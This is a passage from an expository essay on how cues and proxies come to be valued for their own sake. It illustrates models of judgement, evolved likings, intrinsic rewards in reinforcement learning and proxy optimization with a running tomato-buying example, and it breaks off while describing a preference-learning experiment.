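If people judge this way, a feature should shift their judgement in the same direction as its actual correlation with what they are judging. Cunningham lists several cases where it does. Blue objects look further away, and the air does make distant objects bluer. Cold objects feel heavier, and heavier objects do draw more heat from the hand. These cases are weak evidence, because psychologists mostly found the influence first and the matching correlation afterwards. Cases where the correlation reverses are stronger evidence. Hot objects also feel heavier than lukewarm ones, as they should if people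 are responding to how much heat passes between the object and the skin. A rat that has just eaten the food at the end of one path in a maze often tries another path next, although simple reinforcement should make it repeat the first.

The same reasoning explains why a tomato's neighbours affect how good it looks. Cunningham shows that a neighbour's redness should raise the estimate if the two tomatoes' true values are more closely correlated than the errors in reading them, and lower it if the errors are more closely correlated. Suppose she judges by colour alone, and one lamp lights two unrelated tomatoes, so that the errors correlate at 0.5. Each extra point of redness in the second tomato should then lower her estimate of the first by 0.13, because it suggests that the lamp is making both look red. If the two came from the same plant and she saw them in ordinary daylight, a red neighbour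 should raise her estimate.

### The lens model

Researchers have often used the psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model to measure how people weigh cues. The target gives off many cues, as an object scatters light, and the judge combines them into one estimate, as a lens focuses the light. A cue's validity is how closely it correlates with the target. With the variances above, the correlation with taste is 0.71 for colour and 0.45 for touch.

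The researcher fits two formulas to the same cues, one for the world and one for the judge. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* writes them as a pair of linear regressions, which for the tomatoes would be:

taste = b₁ × touch + b₂ × colour + error

her rating = w₁ × touch + w₂ × colour + error

Her achievement is the correlation between her ratings and the taste. It is roughly the product of three numbers:

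achievement ≈ Rₑ × G × Rₛ

Rₑ is the environment's predictability, or how well the best formula predicts taste from the cues. G is the match of weights, measured as the correlation between her formula's predictions and the best formula's. Rₛ is her consistency, or how closely her ratings follow her own formula. The full equation adds a term for anything both straight-line formulas miss, such as a combination of cues she has learned to spot.

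For the novice, the cues predict taste with an Rₑ of 0.75. Suppose she gives touch and colour equal weight, although colour deserves four times as much. Her G is still 0.89 despite this large mistake, because touch also carries some information about taste. If her consistency, Rₛ, is 0.9, her achievement is about 0.60. Replacing her with her own formula would raise Rₛ to 1 and achievement to 0.67, which is how Goldberg's formulas could outperform the clinicians they were modelled on.

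Dyeing the tomatoes changes two of the three numbers, even though the shopper judges them as she did before. If she used the best weights before the dye, with a consistency of 0.9, her achievement was 0.67. Touch is now the only useful cue, so predictability falls to 0.45. The match between her weights and the best ones falls from 1 to 0.37, and her achievement drops to 0.15. The model therefore measures separately how hard the tomatoes have become to judge and how outdated her weights are.

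*A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* describes a study by Einhorn in which physicians looked at biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease and judged how severe the cancer was. The slides served as the cues, and Einhorn compared the physicians' judgements with the target, which was how many months each patient went on to live.

In *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth pooled lens-model results from 249 task environments in 86 papers. They found fairly high achievement on average and noted that people can perform about equally well in noisy and predictable environments. A smaller meta-analysis, of 29 studies with 1,032 people, found a more moderate average achievement of 0.42, with a low of 0.22 for studies in psychology. Low achievement need not mean that people judge badly, because no judge can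 exceed the limit that Rₑ sets.

These averages come largely from tasks in which somebody has already prepared the cues. *The effect of improving task representativeness on capturing nurses' risk assessment judgements* compared nurses who read written cases with nurses who assessed realistic physical simulations of patients. Nurses were less accurate with the simulated patients. Their consistency was no different, but their G was lower, meaning that their use of the vital signs matched less closely how those signs relate to the outcome. So tasks with prepared cues may overstate how well people weigh cues at a bedside or in a shop.

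A good fit also doesn't show that people multiply and add in their heads. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* criticizes the regression tradition on these grounds, arguing that researchers set out to study how people switch flexibly between cues but ended up measuring how accurate people are. Much the same formula could fit a shopper who judges a tomato by colour and presses it only when the colour is doubtful, and one who always uses both colour and firmness.

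### Encapsulated inference

When the shopper reads a sign saying that the shop dyes its tomatoes, she should be able to give colour no weight. Cunningham's model of encapsulated inference explains why she may fail even if she believes the sign and tries hard.

Cunningham (2013), in *Biases and Implicit Knowledge*, introduces the idea with an auction of baseball cards. A bidder can spot forgeries but doesn't remember what the cards are worth. His sister remembers the price of every card but can't spot forgeries, and she tells him only what she thinks a whole packet is worth. Two packets are identical except that one contains a forged Babe Ruth and the other a forged Ty Cobb. The sister names different totals. The bidder knows that both forgeries are worthless, but he doesn't know how much to subtract for each, so he bids different amounts for packets of equal value.

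The sister represents a person's automatic judgement, and the bidder her conscious thought. Let x be the information behind the automatic judgement, including what past experience has taught it about each feature, and let z be what only conscious thought knows, such as the fact that the tomatoes are dyed. E[v | x] means the best estimate of v given x. If the shopper could pool everything in her head, she would arrive at

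E[v | x, z]

But her conscious mind receives only the result of the automatic judgement, so the best it can do is

E[v | E[v | x], z]

Bias is the difference between the two. She can see that the tomato is red, but she can't tell how many points the redness added to her good feeling.

Roughly speaking, a bias occurs only when three conditions hold together:

1. The automatic system has information that conscious thought did not expect.
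2. Conscious thought has information that the automatic system did not expect.
3. The two pieces of information interact, so that what one of them implies about value depends on the other.

Suppose experience has taught the shopper's automatic system that redness adds 6 points and paleness takes away 6, while firmness adds 2 and softness takes away 2. She doesn't consciously know these figures. If asked, she would guess zero for both colour and firmness, and be equally unsure about each. A firm red tomato gives her a feeling worth 8. She knows about the dye, so only the firmness should count, and the pooled answer is 2. But she can't tell how much of the 8 comes from colour and how much from firmness. Her best guess is that each contributes half, so she rates the tomato at 4.

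On another day she picks up a pale tomato that is just as firm. The feeling is now 2 − 6 = −4, so she rates the tomato at −2. She has rated the two tomatoes 6 points apart because of a colour she knows is irrelevant. Following half of the feeling doesn't help her with these two tomatoes, but it is still a sensible policy, since over many possible histories it would halve her expected squared error compared with ignoring the feeling.

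Removing any one of the three conditions eliminates the bias. If she knew that redness was worth 6 points to her, she could subtract them. If there were no dye, she could accept the 8 without adjusting it. If the news added something, such as a free bunch of basil worth 3 points with every tomato, she could add 3 to the feeling without knowing what produced it. Cunningham (2015), in *Hierarchical Aggregation of Information and Decision-Making*, proves a general version of this last result when the two kinds of information are independent. The dye is different because it changes what the automatic system's information means.

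### What comparisons reveal

If the shopper holds the two firm tomatoes side by side, her feelings are 8 for the red one and −4 for the pale one. The tomatoes differ only in colour, so colour must account for the whole gap of 12, adding 6 points for red and subtracting 6 for pale. When she removes this effect, she rates both tomatoes at 2. By comparing them, she learns how much colour affects her feelings, which she could not have found out by introspection.

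This works so well only because the tomatoes are alike in everything else. If she chooses between a soft red tomato and a firm pale one, her feelings are 4 and −4, and she can't tell whether redness or softness is responsible for the gap. She again attributes half of each feeling to texture and chooses the soft red tomato, although only firmness matters and experience has taught her that firm is better. Cunningham calls this pattern of choices a "figure 8". She is indifferent to colour whenever two tomatoes have the same texture, but chooses red whenever they differ in texture. No single ranking of the four kinds of tomato fits those choices, but they make sense if she knows that colour is irrelevant and has a hidden association in favour of red. More options would help, and with enough of them, differing in enough ways, she could work out every weight.

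Experiments give this some support. Mazar and colleagues asked people what they would pay for an item and told them how likely various prices were. A public coin flip decided which of two sets of likelihoods applied. People offered more when the most common price was high, although this should not have changed what the item was worth to them. The gap almost vanished when they saw both sets at once. Christopher Hsee found that people who saw only one serving of ice cream would pay more for 7 ounces overflowing a small cup than for 8 ounces in a cup that was too big. They relied on how full the cup was, whereas people who saw both servings could compare the amounts and would pay more for the 8 ounces.

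Cunningham argues that rival explanations cover only part of this. If people overlooked some features, they should often choose a plainly worse option, but Carbone and Hey found such choices in only 0.3 per cent of cases in an experiment with gambles. By comparison, people chose inconsistently in 12 per cent of cases when they faced the same pair twice. Higher stakes should also eliminate inattention, yet many biases persist when stakes are high. If people were only unsure of their preferences, their choices would vary but wouldn't lean towards irrelevant features.

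A simpler possibility is that people like to look consistent. Cunningham accepts that it would challenge his model if people were consistent only when somebody was watching. Researchers also disagree about what people say when they see both versions of a problem. In *Mind, rationality, and cognition* (Chater, Felin and colleagues, 2017), a published debate, Keith Stanovich reports that people often agree afterwards that the two versions are identical and that the wording should not have influenced them. Barry Schwartz cites a study by Deborah Frisch in which most of those who had answered the two versions differently insisted, when shown both, that the problems were not the same. If Frisch's participants were right about themselves, at least some framing effects reflect something people care about, and further comparison will not remove those effects.

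Side-by-side comparison may also help to distinguish a cue from something people value for its own sake. Under Cunningham's rule, a feature's influence is a bias if it shrinks when two cases differ only in that feature. Otherwise, it may be a real preference. A shopper who still chooses the redder of two equally firm, dyed tomatoes may like redness itself, or she may have an encapsulated preference, which affects her choice directly, whatever she believes. The rule is less reliable when people have a reason to hide what influences them. Cunningham suggests applying it to judges whose verdicts vary with the defendant's name, but a judge who sees two cases that differ only in the name will know what the researcher is testing.

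The model also implies that trying to disregard an irrelevant cue is likely to fail, so Cunningham recommends physically removing it. A shopper who knows about the dye would do better to close her eyes and judge the tomato by pressing it.

### Is perception a partial copy of the scene?

Each of these models starts from a target and a list of cues. In *Rationality, perception, and the all-seeing eye*, Felin, Koenderink and Krueger (2016) object to the view of perception they find behind such models. In Simon's work on limited rationality, an animal looking for food sees a circular patch of ground around itself and chooses from what the patch contains. Felin and colleagues say this treats perception as a camera with a narrow field of view, which accurately copies part of the scene. They say it also requires someone, usually the scientist, who can see the whole scene and say what the animal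 missed, an assumption they call the all-seeing eye.

Felin and colleagues argue that what an organism perceives depends on what it is looking for. Many species of frog will not recognize a fly right in front of them unless it moves. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, people counting the passes in a basketball video failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the scene. Felin and colleagues think the viewers missed the gorilla because it was irrelevant to their question, just as they missed any number of other things in the scene, and so don't regard this as a failure to see what was there.

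The psychologist David Funder replies in the published debate that this goes too far. An observer with no passes to count could look at the players and then at the gorilla to get a fuller view. He thinks the part of the world humans can observe is real enough for human purposes. Felin and colleagues accept the facts but answer that a scene has too many of them. If two players bump into each other, it could be an accident, bullying or flirting, and pooling more observers' reports won't settle which of these matters, or whether the bump matters at all.

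Gerd Gigerenzer accepts much of the criticism of Kahneman but denies that it applies to his own work, because a cue can be useful without being part of an accurate copy of the world. For example, shaded dots on a page look like hollows if they are dark at the top and bumps if they are dark at the bottom, because the visual system assumes a single light from above. Both impressions are false on a flat page, but the same assumption usually gives the right answer in a world with one sun. He and two colleagues add the example of an ant that cannot measure a possible nest site. It lays a scent trail of fixed length, walks through the site again and judges the size by how often it crosses the trail, which it can do without any internal likeness of the nest.

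This reply also defends the precision-weighting model. The shopper's touch is evidence of taste because the two are correlated, and it doesn't have to be an imprecise perception of the taste itself. "Limited perception" can just mean that her evidence leaves her uncertain about the target.

The complaint about the all-seeing scientist applies to some models more than others. In a lens study, the researcher has to choose a target, and survival after a diagnosis is easier to defend than a score for a good career. Cunningham's definition of bias doesn't need an outside view, because it compares the shopper's judgement with what she would conclude from all the information already in her head. Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford make a related point about economics. Someone who prefers coffee to tea, tea to milk and milk to coffee will pay a small fee for each swap and end up with the drink she started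 with. An observer can see the mistake without knowing which drink is best.

Stanovich thinks the important questions are whether the environment contains useful cues, and whether other people have noticed which cues someone relies on and begun to arrange them for profit, as advertisers and supermarkets do. He considers the whole dispute about perception irrelevant. The owner of the shop with the dye has arranged a cue for profit, and can do so without a theory of vision, knowing only that red tomatoes sell.

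Felin and colleagues make a better argument about what they call the problem of cues. Theories of judgement describe how people search through, order and weigh cues, but not what makes something a cue. Karl Popper once told a lecture audience simply to observe, expecting them to wonder what they should observe. Felin and colleagues imagine a murder in the same hall. Wine stains, text messages, cigar butts and seating plans could all be evidence, and a detective who tried to collect everything would never finish. She first needs a suspicion, which makes some of these things clues.

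The formulas above all start with touch and colour as the cues and don't explain how the shopper came to consider those two. A tomato also has a weight, a smell, a sticker, a position in the box and a small scar near the stem, and she cannot learn the value of all of them from a few weeks of dinners. Gigerenzer and his colleagues would say that natural selection has partly narrowed the list of cues, which is plausible for smell but not for stickers. Earlier learning may narrow it further. Her present aims must also narrow it, since someone choosing tomatoes for a painting will notice different things from someone choosing them for a salad.

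That is a problem for the strong version of the learned-proxy account. Two shoppers could handle the same tomatoes and eat the same dinners, yet learn to like different features because they were looking for different things. To predict what each came to prefer, one would need to know what she already wanted as well as what she had handled and eaten.

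## Models in which a proxy becomes an end

A shopper who learns that a tomato's redness has nothing to do with its taste, and who knows how much redness used to sway her, can leave it out of her estimate of taste. If she still wants the red tomato, she is no longer using its colour as evidence. Several economists and computer scientists have modelled why a creature might want a proxy for its own sake, even though using it only as evidence of something else seems more flexible.

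### A pull that knowledge does not remove

Cunningham calls such a pull an encapsulated preference. Encapsulated inference affects a choice by misleading conscious thought, but an encapsulated preference acts on the choice directly. As a simplification, Cunningham lets choice follow a weighted average:

value that guides choice = λ × automatic judgement + (1 − λ) × reflective judgement

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. The novice's automatic judgement put the dyed tomato 8.9 points above average. Suppose she knows about the dye and corrects for it completely, so that her reflective judgement is 0. If the two judgements have equal weight, their average is still about 4.4, and she will choose this tomato over an undyed one that both judgements put at 4.

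Comparing tomatoes side by side doesn't help here, since she already knows how much the colour contributes to her feeling. She can avoid the cue instead. Cunningham mentions people who look away from the needle when they give blood, or who buy a house to force themselves to save. Others make rules, such as no ice cream without a visit to the gym. He also expects the pull to be stronger when the thing is in view (a croissant is harder to refuse once you can smell it) and when the person is distracted.

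These are everyday observations, and other theories of self-control also explain some of them. Cunningham notes that tempted people often talk themselves into giving in and then choose wholeheartedly. The weighted average doesn't capture this, because the reflective judgement in the formula stays at 0 however strong the temptation is.

Cunningham has two guesses about why evolution would build in a liking for sugar and not just the knowledge that sugar is nourishing. Knowledge may be harder to build in, because each brain grows differently. A liking may also be safer, because a person who reasons badly can't argue herself out of it. Neither guess explains why a liking someone picked up during her life, such as one for the smell of coffee, should also persist despite what she knows. He says this is hard to answer.

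### Why natural selection might favour liking the means

*Information, evolution and utility* (Samuelson and Swinkels, 2006) shows that, if only descendants count in evolution, wanting descendants and treating food and sex as ways to get them is the best design only for a creature that interprets its evidence correctly.

Imagine a forager who has found some food and must decide whether to eat it. She survives to reproduce with probability p if she eats and q if she doesn't. Samuelson and Swinkels make three main assumptions:

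- She receives a signal about p and another about q, and she turns both into estimates by the same rule, even if one signal is much more reliable than the other.
- Success is worth 1 to her, and the act of eating is worth an extra amount y, which may be zero.
- Natural selection settles on whatever y gives the highest chance of success.

Let d be her estimate of p minus her estimate of q. She eats when y + d is greater than 0, so she is undecided when d = −y. The argument turns on these undecided cases. If eating is on average the better choice in them, a slightly stronger liking for food would tip her into eating and raise her chance of success. If it is on average the worse choice, a slightly weaker liking would help. Provided that her estimate and the true advantage tend to rise together, selection comes to rest where neither change helps:

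E[p − q | d = −y] = 0

Liking food for itself is therefore useless (y = 0) only if eating and not eating are equally good on average in the cases where she thinks they are equally good.

In one example, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the forager perceives it perfectly. The true q is always 1/3, but her signal about it is a random number between 0 and 1, which she takes at face value. When she thinks the options are equal, p averages 1/2, so eating is better by 1/6. The best liking is y = 1/3.

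A forager who doesn't know q succeeds 50 per cent of the time with no liking for food, and about 52.5 per cent of the time with the best liking. One who knew that q was 1/3 and had no special liking for food would succeed 55.6 per cent of the time. But suppose a forager who has inherited the liking then learns the true q. The liking, which had made up for her ignorance, now makes her eat every time, however dangerous the food, and her success rate falls back to 50 per cent.

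This matters for the strong version of the learned-proxy account because the extra third of a point is a liking added to the forager's existing estimate, and is not itself an estimate of anything. The liking remains when her estimate improves. Food has become partly an end for her, although selection favoured the liking only because of what eating led to.

The result depends on her using a single rule for all signals. If she could treat each signal according to its reliability, wanting only success would be best. Samuelson and Swinkels defend the assumption by comparing what selection would have to achieve in each case. People would come to eat carrots if those who happened to like them a little more left more descendants, but for people to understand why carrots are good for them, selection would have to build knowledge of vitamin A and its effects into the brain by trial and error. A person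 also couldn't learn from her own life which nutrients lead to healthy births, or that famine may follow many generations of plenty. The result still holds if selection can choose a better single rule. In a variant of the example where q differs between kinds of situation, each rule makes y = 0 the best liking for only one value of q.

### Which means become ends

In this model a liking corrects an error, so the strongest likings need not be for the most valuable things. An important activity needs no liking of its own if people already understand what it leads to. People who like sex and know that courtship leads to it don't also need a taste for courtship. The push should be very strong when a person's own information is nearly worthless. Samuelson and Swinkels suggest blinking as an example, since hardly anyone ever has a good reason to go without it for long.

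They use the same idea to explain why many people fear snakes and few fear mushrooms. Suppose that each walk through a snake-infested swamp carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal bite and is otherwise uneventful, while a poisonous mushroom kills 2 in 1,000 people who eat it and makes the rest very ill. Eating the mushroom once is twice as likely to kill as crossing the swamp once. But someone who wrongly thinks the mushroom is safe will almost certainly survive her first meal and never eat it again, while someone who wrongly thinks the swamp is safe will keep crossing it. After 1,000 crossings, she has a 63 per cent chance of being dead. Inborn fear is most useful against dangers that experience gives no warning of, because people can learn to avoid the others themselves. If this is right, it also suggests which values people should learn and which they should be born with.

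The model can also explain why a steak on the table is harder to refuse than one in the freezer. The forager knows fairly well how good this season's hunting is, because she can see where the animals are. She knows much less about whether she can safely skip a meal, because a famine could come after years of plenty. Selection should therefore give her own judgement more weight when she decides whether to hunt than when the food is in front of her. A moderate liking for steak combined with a pang at leaving a visible steak uneaten can produce this difference, which a single fixed liking can't. In one numerical example, the best design has a liking of 1/8 for the food and a penalty of 1/4 for walking away from it. Someone with these feelings would be happier if she had never seen the steak, which gives a reason for the avoidance that Cunningham describes.

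All this is theory. Samuelson and Swinkels do not measure any real forager's errors or chances of survival, and the facts they explain about snakes, blinking and steaks were already known. Their explanation also covers only likings with a long evolutionary history, so it does not settle Cunningham's puzzle about coffee.

### Happiness that registers only limited differences

The forager in that model misreads the world but feels her own utility exactly. Rayo and Becker (2005), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, study the opposite problem. Their forager knows how each action affects the fruit she is likely to collect, and compares actions by how happy she expects them to make her. Her happiness has a lower and an upper limit, which can be set at 0 and 1, and if the levels she expects from two actions are too close together, she can't tell which action is better.

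Suppose the smallest difference in happiness she can notice is 0.05, her best plan yields 10 pieces of fruit on average, and a slightly worse plan yields 9. Luck moves the haul up or down, typically by about 2 pieces. If her happiness rose evenly from 0 for no fruit to 1 for 100 pieces, the two plans would differ by only 0.01 on average, and she could not tell which was better. Now suppose her happiness is 1 whenever she collects at least 10 pieces and 0 otherwise. The better plan reaches 10 half of the time and the worse one about 31 per cent of the time, so the average difference is 0.19, which she can easily notice.

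Rayo and Becker prove that a single jump of this kind is the best possible design under their assumptions. They also prove that as the smallest noticeable difference shrinks, the best position for the jump approaches the average haul from the best available action. The jump is abrupt because the basic model assumes that extreme happiness puts no burden on the body. If it does, the best curve is a smooth S that is steepest near the same point.

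If the trees improve and the two plans now yield 40 and 39, a jump in happiness at 10 becomes useless, because both plans would almost always make her happy. The benchmark has to move with her opportunities. If good or bad luck carries over from one season to the next, last season's haul may be the best predictor of this season's, so she should be happy only if she beats it. If everyone in the area has the same weather, her neighbours' average haul shows what was possible, so she should be happy only if she beats that average. In the version they published in 2007, Rayo and Becker write that evolution favours happiness that measures success "in relative terms".

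When both kinds of benchmark apply, the forager compares her improvement with her neighbours' improvement. If they suddenly become richer and stay richer, she minds at first and then gets used to it.

So the forager ends up pursuing a proxy. The target is more fruit, but her happiness depends on doing better than last year or better than the neighbours. This might explain part of the behaviour of Mill's miser. If his happiness depends on having more than before, he has a reason to keep accumulating however much he owns. But this doesn't explain why he loses interest in what the money could buy.

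*Why known unknowns may be better than knowns*, a note replying to the model, argues that a forager with coarse feelings can do much better than this by drawing inferences from the differences she fails to feel. Suppose she can't tell A from B or B from C, but can feel that C is better than A. She can infer that B is better than A, because otherwise she would feel that C is better than B. The note concludes that a person who reasons this way will choose the best action almost regardless of how coarse her feelings are, and that evolution would then favour a different happiness function. The jump is therefore the best design only for a creature that acts on its feelings without drawing inferences from them.

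### A simulated bird that does better with the wrong goal

Computer simulations allow a more direct test, because a programmer can give the same agent different goals and count the results. *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Programmers usually reward an agent for exactly what they want it to achieve. The paper examines whether an agent with limited abilities would achieve more of what its programmers want if they rewarded it for something else.

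In one of the five experiments, the agent is a bird on a three-by-three grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm is at the end of one corridor. When the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two. The designer wants the bird to eat as many worms as possible. The bird can plan as far ahead as it needs to, but it can't see a worm until it is on the same square, and it doesn't remember where it has already looked.

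The researchers searched for the best mixture of two rewards, one for eating and one for taking an action that the bird had not taken recently on the same square. The second reward was 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took that action there. It was 0 for an action taken one step earlier and 0.9 for one taken ten steps earlier. In the best mixture, eating had a weight of 0.147 and the second reward had a weight of 0.989.

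| Bird | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded only for eating | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Moving at random | 0.0060 | about 1,200 |
| Best mixture of rewards | 0.0745 | about 14,900 |
| Able to keep track of where it has looked | 0.1153 | about 23,100 |

The bird that was rewarded only for worms did far worse than one that moved at random. It probably kept going back to a place where it had once found a worm, since its own experience gave it no reason to expect one anywhere else. The recency reward kept the bird moving through all the corridors, which made up for much of its lack of memory.

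Another experiment shows that the benefit comes from the bird's limits. This time the bird could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. It never needed to plan more than eight steps in this world, and when it could plan at least that far, no reward did better than the designer's own goal. When it could not plan at all, it acted at random whatever the reward. Between these extremes, a reward that differed from the designer's goal helped, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further ahead. Similarly, a liking for food raised the forager's success only while she did not know q.

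*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, treats natural selection as a designer that uses an animal's inborn rewards to achieve evolutionary success. Curiosity would then be a liking for exploration that selection favoured because animals can't see where the food is. An animal could enjoy exploring without expecting anything from it.

The simulations are limited evidence about living creatures. The researchers chose recency because they expected it to help, and they found the right mixture by trying many and counting worms. Natural selection also tries many designs, but the simulations don't show that it would find this one. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards*, a later paper on the same framework, notes that computing the best reward remains a big challenge. The bird's reward function also never changes during its life, so the experiments show why an animal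 might start out with a liking for novelty, but not how a person could acquire a new end by learning.

### When pursuing a proxy does harm

Sorg and his co-authors chose the bird's reward by counting worms. The designer's own goal was among the candidates, so the chosen reward could hardly do worse than that goal. People mostly pick up proxies without this check. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) asks when maximizing a proxy leads to bad outcomes. He takes a model that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published in 2020 to study AI systems with simplified goals, and applies it to proxies in general, such as test scores for education or step counts for health.

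The model has no uncertainty and represents a state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each feature that matters. Raising any feature uses up some of a limited budget. True utility depends on all the features, while the proxy depends on only some of them, perhaps because the rest are hard to measure.

Neth's example has two features, x and y, which could be happiness and beauty. True utility is x + y. Neither feature can fall below 0, and the budget is

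2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

The best possible state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. Suppose a person can measure only x and maximizes it. She ends up with y at 0 and x at about 4.25, so her total is also 4.25. She has lost 1.75 if she started at (3, 3), where the total was 6, but gained 0.25 if she started at (2, 2), where it was 4.

Most of the loss comes late. Starting from (3, 3), she can raise x to about 3.58 without reducing y, which raises her total from 6 to 6.58. After that, she can raise x only by giving up some y. When x reaches 4, y has fallen to 2 and her total is back to 6. Raising x by the last quarter of a point reduces y from 2 to 0. Starting from (2, 2), she can raise x to 4 without reducing y, which raises her total from 4 to 6, but she then loses most of that gain as she keeps raising x.

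Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that maximizing a proxy drives every feature the proxy leaves out to its lowest level. If an omitted feature is still above that level, lowering it slightly would free some of the budget, which could be spent on a feature the proxy does count. The proxy would then rise, so it had not been maximized.

Driving the omitted features to their lowest levels isn't always bad, so the theorem doesn't show that pursuing a proxy does harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell added a condition that they called compactness. Roughly, it requires that from any affordable state, moving ever further in any direction will eventually either break the budget or bring true utility below any level one cares to name. Neth has two objections. The condition holds in his example wherever the person starts, yet she gains if she starts at (2, 2), because y can't fall below 0. It also rules out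 any value scale with a worst possible level, although a proxy can plainly do harm on such a scale. He proposes two other conditions:

- Minimal Balance: every affordable state with the highest possible true utility has at least one omitted feature above its lowest level. If this holds, maximizing the proxy never leads to the best state.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is now above its lowest level, and every affordable state in which that feature is at its lowest level is worse than the present one. If this holds, maximizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now.

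Minimal Balance holds from both starting points, since the best state has y at 3.32. Actual Balance holds at (3, 3), where the total is 6 and no feasible state with y at 0 has a total above 4.25, but it fails at (2, 2). So whether the proxy harms her depends partly on how well she was already doing in the respects it leaves out. Neth gives the example of a university department that maximizes its number of publications. The department will end up worse off if its papers now have some significance and no number of insignificant papers would be as good.

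Redness differs from these proxies because it isn't part of what the shopper wants from a tomato. Neth points out that the theorem still applies, because the proof requires the proxy only to increase with the features it counts. But the proof also requires the features to compete for the same budget. A shopper who picks the reddest tomato from a box doesn't make it taste any worse. Colour and flavour compete on the farm, where a grower who sells by colour can put all his effort into colour rather than flavour. So a liking for redness could be harmless in one shopper but harmful once enough shoppers share it and growers respond.

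The theorem also concerns someone who maximizes a single proxy. Most people have many competing likings. For example, someone who loves money usually also wants food and company. Neth agrees that using several proxies can help, but they can all still miss the same thing.

Neth considers early stopping a plausible remedy. A person pursues the proxy, watches whether things are getting better overall, and stops when they begin to get worse. In the example, that would let someone who started at (2, 2) keep her total of 6. This works only if she can tell whether her true utility is rising or falling, and he warns that the effects may be slow to appear or may have other causes. A shopper finds out within a day or so that her tomatoes have become bland, but someone who has spent twenty years pursuing a higher salary may have much more trouble noticing when the pursuit stopped making her life better.

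## Experiments on how people learn to like features

Models can show that liking a means for its own sake would be useful, but not that people learn to do so during their lives. Experimenters can test this more directly by pairing an arbitrary feature with something good, such as points in a game or a pleasant picture. If the learned-proxy account is right, people should then choose the feature more often and like it more. The account has more difficulty explaining why likings change when there was no reward to learn from.

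### Learning about colours and shapes

The simple learning rule can attach a value to a feature, such as redness, or to a whole kind of tomato, such as small, firm, red ones. Researchers call the first method feature-based learning and the second object-based learning. If tomatoes have m features and each feature can take n forms, there are nᵐ kinds of tomato but only n × m feature values. With three features and three forms of each, a shopper has to learn 9 values by feature or 27 by object. Learning by feature also lets her update three values after every dinner instead of one, and guess the taste of a combination she has never tried.

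Learning by feature can mislead. Suppose a shopper finds that round red tomatoes and long yellow ones taste good nine times in ten, while long red ones and round yellow ones taste good one time in ten. If she eats all four kinds equally often, red, yellow, round and long tomatoes each taste good half of the time. She would learn nothing by tracking color and shape separately, but if she kept track of each kind, she would soon know which to buy.

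Farashahi, Rowe and colleagues (2017), in *Feature-based learning improves adaptability without compromising precision*, simulated learning by feature and learning by object. Where features were a fairly good guide to reward, the feature-based learner's estimates were more accurate at first, but the object-based learner's eventually became more accurate. An object-based learner can adapt faster by giving more weight to each new outcome, but this makes its estimates noisier. Learning by feature should therefore work best when options have many features and rewards keep changing.

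They then tested people, who in Experiment 1 repeatedly chose between two objects from a set of four: a red square, a red triangle, a blue square and a blue triangle. Each object had its own chance of giving a reward, and these chances changed unpredictably from one block of 48 trials to the next. There were four objects and four features, so learning by feature did not reduce the number of values to learn. Experiment 2 was similar, except that colour and shape were a poor guide to an object's chance of reward.

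Farashahi and colleagues fitted learning models to each person's choices and scored the models on fit, with a penalty for complexity. In Experiment 1, feature-based models scored better than object-based ones by about 35 points on average among 43 people. In Experiment 2, object-based models scored better by about 30 points, but among only 21 people, who varied a great deal. The researchers excluded nearly a third of the 92 participants across the two experiments from the comparison because they did no better than chance.

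In two further experiments, the chances of reward stayed fixed and there were more objects to learn about. People began by learning about features and gradually shifted to learning about objects. This shift was smaller when there were more objects, or when features were a better guide to reward. This suggests that people are more likely to learn to like features when they choose among many unfamiliar objects. A shopper who buys from a different stall every week may come to like redness, whereas someone who has grown the same four varieties for years may just like two of them.

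People also have to find out which features to learn about. Niv, Daniel and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning in Multidimensional Environments Relies on Attention Mechanisms*, proposed that the brain narrows a problem to the dimensions that predict reward, such as colour or shape, and concluded that attention selects these dimensions by trial and error. An eye-tracking and brain-imaging study, *Dynamic Interaction between Reinforcement Learning and Attention in Multidimensional Environments* (2017), used a task in which only one of three dimensions mattered at a time. Attention affected both how people valued the options and how they updated those values.

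*A hierarchical reinforcement learning model explains individual differences in attentional set shifting* expresses the first of these effects as a weighted sum. For a tomato with two features, it would be:

value = a × value of its colour + (1 − a) × value of its texture

Here a is the share of attention that goes to colour. Suppose two shoppers have learned the same values: 8 for red, 2 for pale, 7 for firm and 3 for soft. One gives colour 70 per cent of her attention, so she values a soft red tomato at 6.5 and a firm pale one at 3.5. The other gives it 30 per cent and values them at 4.5 and 5.5, so the two shoppers prefer different tomatoes despite having learned the same values. Experiments like these begin to explain how people select cues, but the experimenter has already limited the cues to two or three dimensions.

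These tasks also measure what people choose when a choice can earn a reward, so someone may pick red squares because those squares are winning, without liking them.

### Liking a feature and thinking that one likes it

A shopper can like redness in tomatoes in two senses. Her functional preference is how strongly her liking for particular tomatoes rises with their redness. Her summarized preference is how much she likes redness in the abstract, which she reports when someone asks, "How much do you like redness in a tomato?"

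Suppose she tries three tomatoes whose redness is 1, 2 and 3, and rates her liking for them 4, 5 and 6. In a better shop, she rates tomatoes of the same redness 7, 8 and 9. An extra point of redness adds one point of liking in either shop, so her functional preference is the same. If her summarized preference were an accurate report of it, she would answer the question the same way whichever shop she had visited.

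In *How Do People Translate their Experiences into Abstract Attribute Preferences?*, Eastwick, Smith and Ledgerwood (2019) gave people a functional preference for an invented trait and then asked how much they valued it. Participants imagined living on a planet where people could move objects with their minds, a power called Melb. At a party they met 24 stick figures, each with a red orb on its head whose size showed how much Melb it had, and decided whether to go on a date with each one. Half of the dates earned 10 points and half lost 10. Participants who turned down a date still found out how many points it would have earned or lost.

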